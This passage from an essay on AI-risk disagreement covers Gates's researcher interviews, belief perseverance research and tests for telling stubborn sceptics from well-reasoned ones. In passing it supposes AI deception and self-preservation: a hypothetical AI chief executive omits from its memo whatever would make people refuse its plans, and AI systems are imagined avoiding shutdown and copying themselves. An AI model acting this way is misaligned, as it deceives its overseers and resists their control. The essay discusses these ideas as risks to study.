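LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are unusual, and they argue in public. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, privately interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates describes the method in a talk, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022). The first email to the researchers didn't mention danger. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates often argued back.

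Gates asked three main questions in the conversations. The first was when AI would be general enough to do a job such as chief executive. The second was whether it is dangerous that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The third was whether such systems would have reason to stop people from shutting them off. To illustrate the third, Gates described an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans. The people want a one-page memo, so the AI leaves out whatever might make them refuse.

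On the first question, 30 of the 97 said at some point that such AI would never exist, usually because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Others thought that creativity or something about human biology was beyond machines. Nine of the 30 also gave a date in the same conversation, with four saying more than 200 years, three saying 50 to 200, and two saying less than 50. So seven of the nine said both that such AI would never exist and that it was at least 50 years away, and either claim would support the advice not to worry yet. This is a very small example of the pattern from the start of this section, though some of the nine may have been thinking aloud about a question they had never considered.

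Researchers were divided about the other two questions. Of the 95 who responded to the one about designers' intentions, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have done both. The same objections kept coming up:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work.
- They will test systems before releasing them.
- Nobody would give a machine a goal like that.
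- People will supervise the machine, or physically stop it.
- Human beings don't share one another's goals perfectly either.

In addition, 17 people thought misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought that AI was less dangerous than other large-scale threats. (Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way.)

The first four objections are predictions that somebody will do the safety work. They can be good reasons for optimism, but they are strange reasons to think the work doesn't matter, because they come true only if enough people think it does. Gates had more sympathy for those who said it is hard to predict how a system will fail until it is nearly built. Gates thought waiting makes sense if AGI is 300 years away, but not if it might be 10 to 40 years away.

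Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. This is a far larger effect than Field found after a few minutes of reading (section 7), as one might expect from an hour's conversation with a well-prepared interviewer.

The result is still hard to interpret because the email didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, so someone who came away more sceptical could honestly answer yes. Researchers who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions were less likely to report a lasting effect, at 45%, compared with about 60% of the rest. During the interview, 13 people had said they might be interested in alignment research if certain conditions were met, but none of them was among the 12 who later did something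 new. Talking to researchers seems to get many of them thinking, but there is little sign here that it changes what they do.

### Belief perseverance

Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives the loss of its evidence. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*. They showed students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the genuine note in each pair. They then told each student that she had done very well (24 right), about average (17) or badly (10), but they had assigned these scores at random.

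Afterwards the experimenters admitted that the score was false and did not reflect the student's ability. They then asked her how many she thought she had really got right, and how well she would do if she tried again. Students given a high false score still rated themselves higher than students given a low one did. In a second experiment, other students watched the whole procedure, including the admission, and still believed that the "successful" students were better at the task.

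This probably happens because people explain a result as soon as they hear it. A student who thinks she got 24 right may recall that she reads a lot of novels and is good at judging people. After the experimenter withdraws the score, she still has those reasons to think she is good at the task. A 1980 study by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross supports this. They gave people invented evidence about whether cautious or reckless people make better firefighters, then told them it was invented. The belief survived more strongly in those who had written an explanation of why it might be true.

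Ross and his colleagues also found that when the experimenters described belief perseverance to the students and explained how it might be affecting them, the students' mistaken views of their own ability mostly disappeared.

These students had no real evidence left after the confession, whereas events have only weakened AI researchers' reasons for calm. If superintelligence now looks 20 years away instead of 50, that is still some comfort. The students were also judging their own ability at an unfamiliar task, with no experience to correct them, while researchers watch AI succeed and fail every day. On the other hand, a researcher who has given talks for ten years on why AI is safe has produced many more explanations than the students did, and has a reputation tied to them.

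The evidence is better for political experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting their forecasts and going back to them when the results were in. Those whose forecasts had failed often kept the theory they had relied on, saying that they had been almost right, or that the event was still coming and they had only been wrong about the timing. So expertise doesn't prevent this. Tetlock's experts weren't talking about AI, though, and some of their excuses may have been true.

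The same psychology applies to people who worry about AI. One early argument was that a machine would follow instructions to the letter and miss what people meant, like a genie. Language models usually understand what people mean quite well. Many worried researchers now say the danger comes from systems that understand what people want but pursue something else. Some of them have always said this, and their argument hasn't changed. But anyone who relied on the earlier argument should be a little less worried than before, unless another reason for worry has replaced it.

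### Several reasons at once

A conclusion can also survive the loss of one reason because other good reasons support it. A doctor may advise against an operation because the patient is frail, the tumour is slow-growing and a drug is available. If the patient gets stronger, the doctor can reasonably repeat the advice. Similarly, a researcher may think catastrophe unlikely because she expects superintelligence to be distant, to be controlled by engineers and to need people to run the power stations. She might have mentioned only the first reason in 2015 because the reporter asked only about dates.

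Even so, her estimate should change when she loses a reason for it. Suppose she thought in 2015 that AI would cause a catastrophe only if superintelligence arrived by 2050, it had the wrong goals, and people failed to stop it. If she gave each a 20% chance given the ones before, her estimate was 0.8%. Language models then lead her to raise the first figure to 80%, which raises her estimate to 3.2%. She may still call that "small" and still oppose an expensive pause. But her estimate has quadrupled, so by the decision rule in section 5 a precaution is now worth four times as much to her. If she says "unlikely" both times, nobody else will notice the change, and she may not either.

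The reasons also have to be independent. In 2019 LeCun listed several lines of defence, which he described as a series of fallbacks in case the safeguards failed. But defences can fail together, just as the steps to a catastrophe can happen together (section 5). A company that forgets one safeguard is likely to forget the others. LeCun's complaint in 2026 that many laboratories don't understand security is a reason to expect this.

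### Telling them apart

A stubborn sceptic and a sceptic with several good reasons can say exactly the same things, but their earlier statements can help distinguish them. A second reason is less likely to be an excuse if the sceptic gave it before the first one failed. This favours LeCun, who was talking about friction in 2014 and safeguards in 2016, long before language models cast doubt on his predicted dates.

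Another test is whether someone becomes less confident after losing a reason. A person with three good reasons who loses one should still be calm, but less calm than before. LeCun does worse on this test. In 2015 he wanted precautions against a very unlikely risk, and by 2026 he was not worried "at all", although by his own account the time had shortened and the engineers had proved careless. He may have learned something that more than made up for this. Eleven years without a disaster is only slight evidence, since most of the people he was arguing with didn't expect one by now either.

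The best evidence would be a forecast written down in advance, along with what the forecaster would conclude if it failed. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and people worried about AI risk to find the sources of their disagreement, and asked them which developments before 2030 would change their estimates. One of the most informative was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Anyone who said in 2023 that this would alarm them, but is unconcerned if it happens, will have to explain why their reaction differs from what they put on record.

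A dated forecast is useful in this way only when the two sides expect different outcomes. Marcus put a date on his denial that AI would kill everyone (section 3), but someone who gives extinction by then a 10% chance also expects people to survive, so humanity's survival would do little to settle the argument.

LeCun claims that AI merely reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. If he had listed in 2023 the fields in which he expected AI to produce nothing new by 2026, we would know whether he had allowed for those two exceptions or had been wrong about them.
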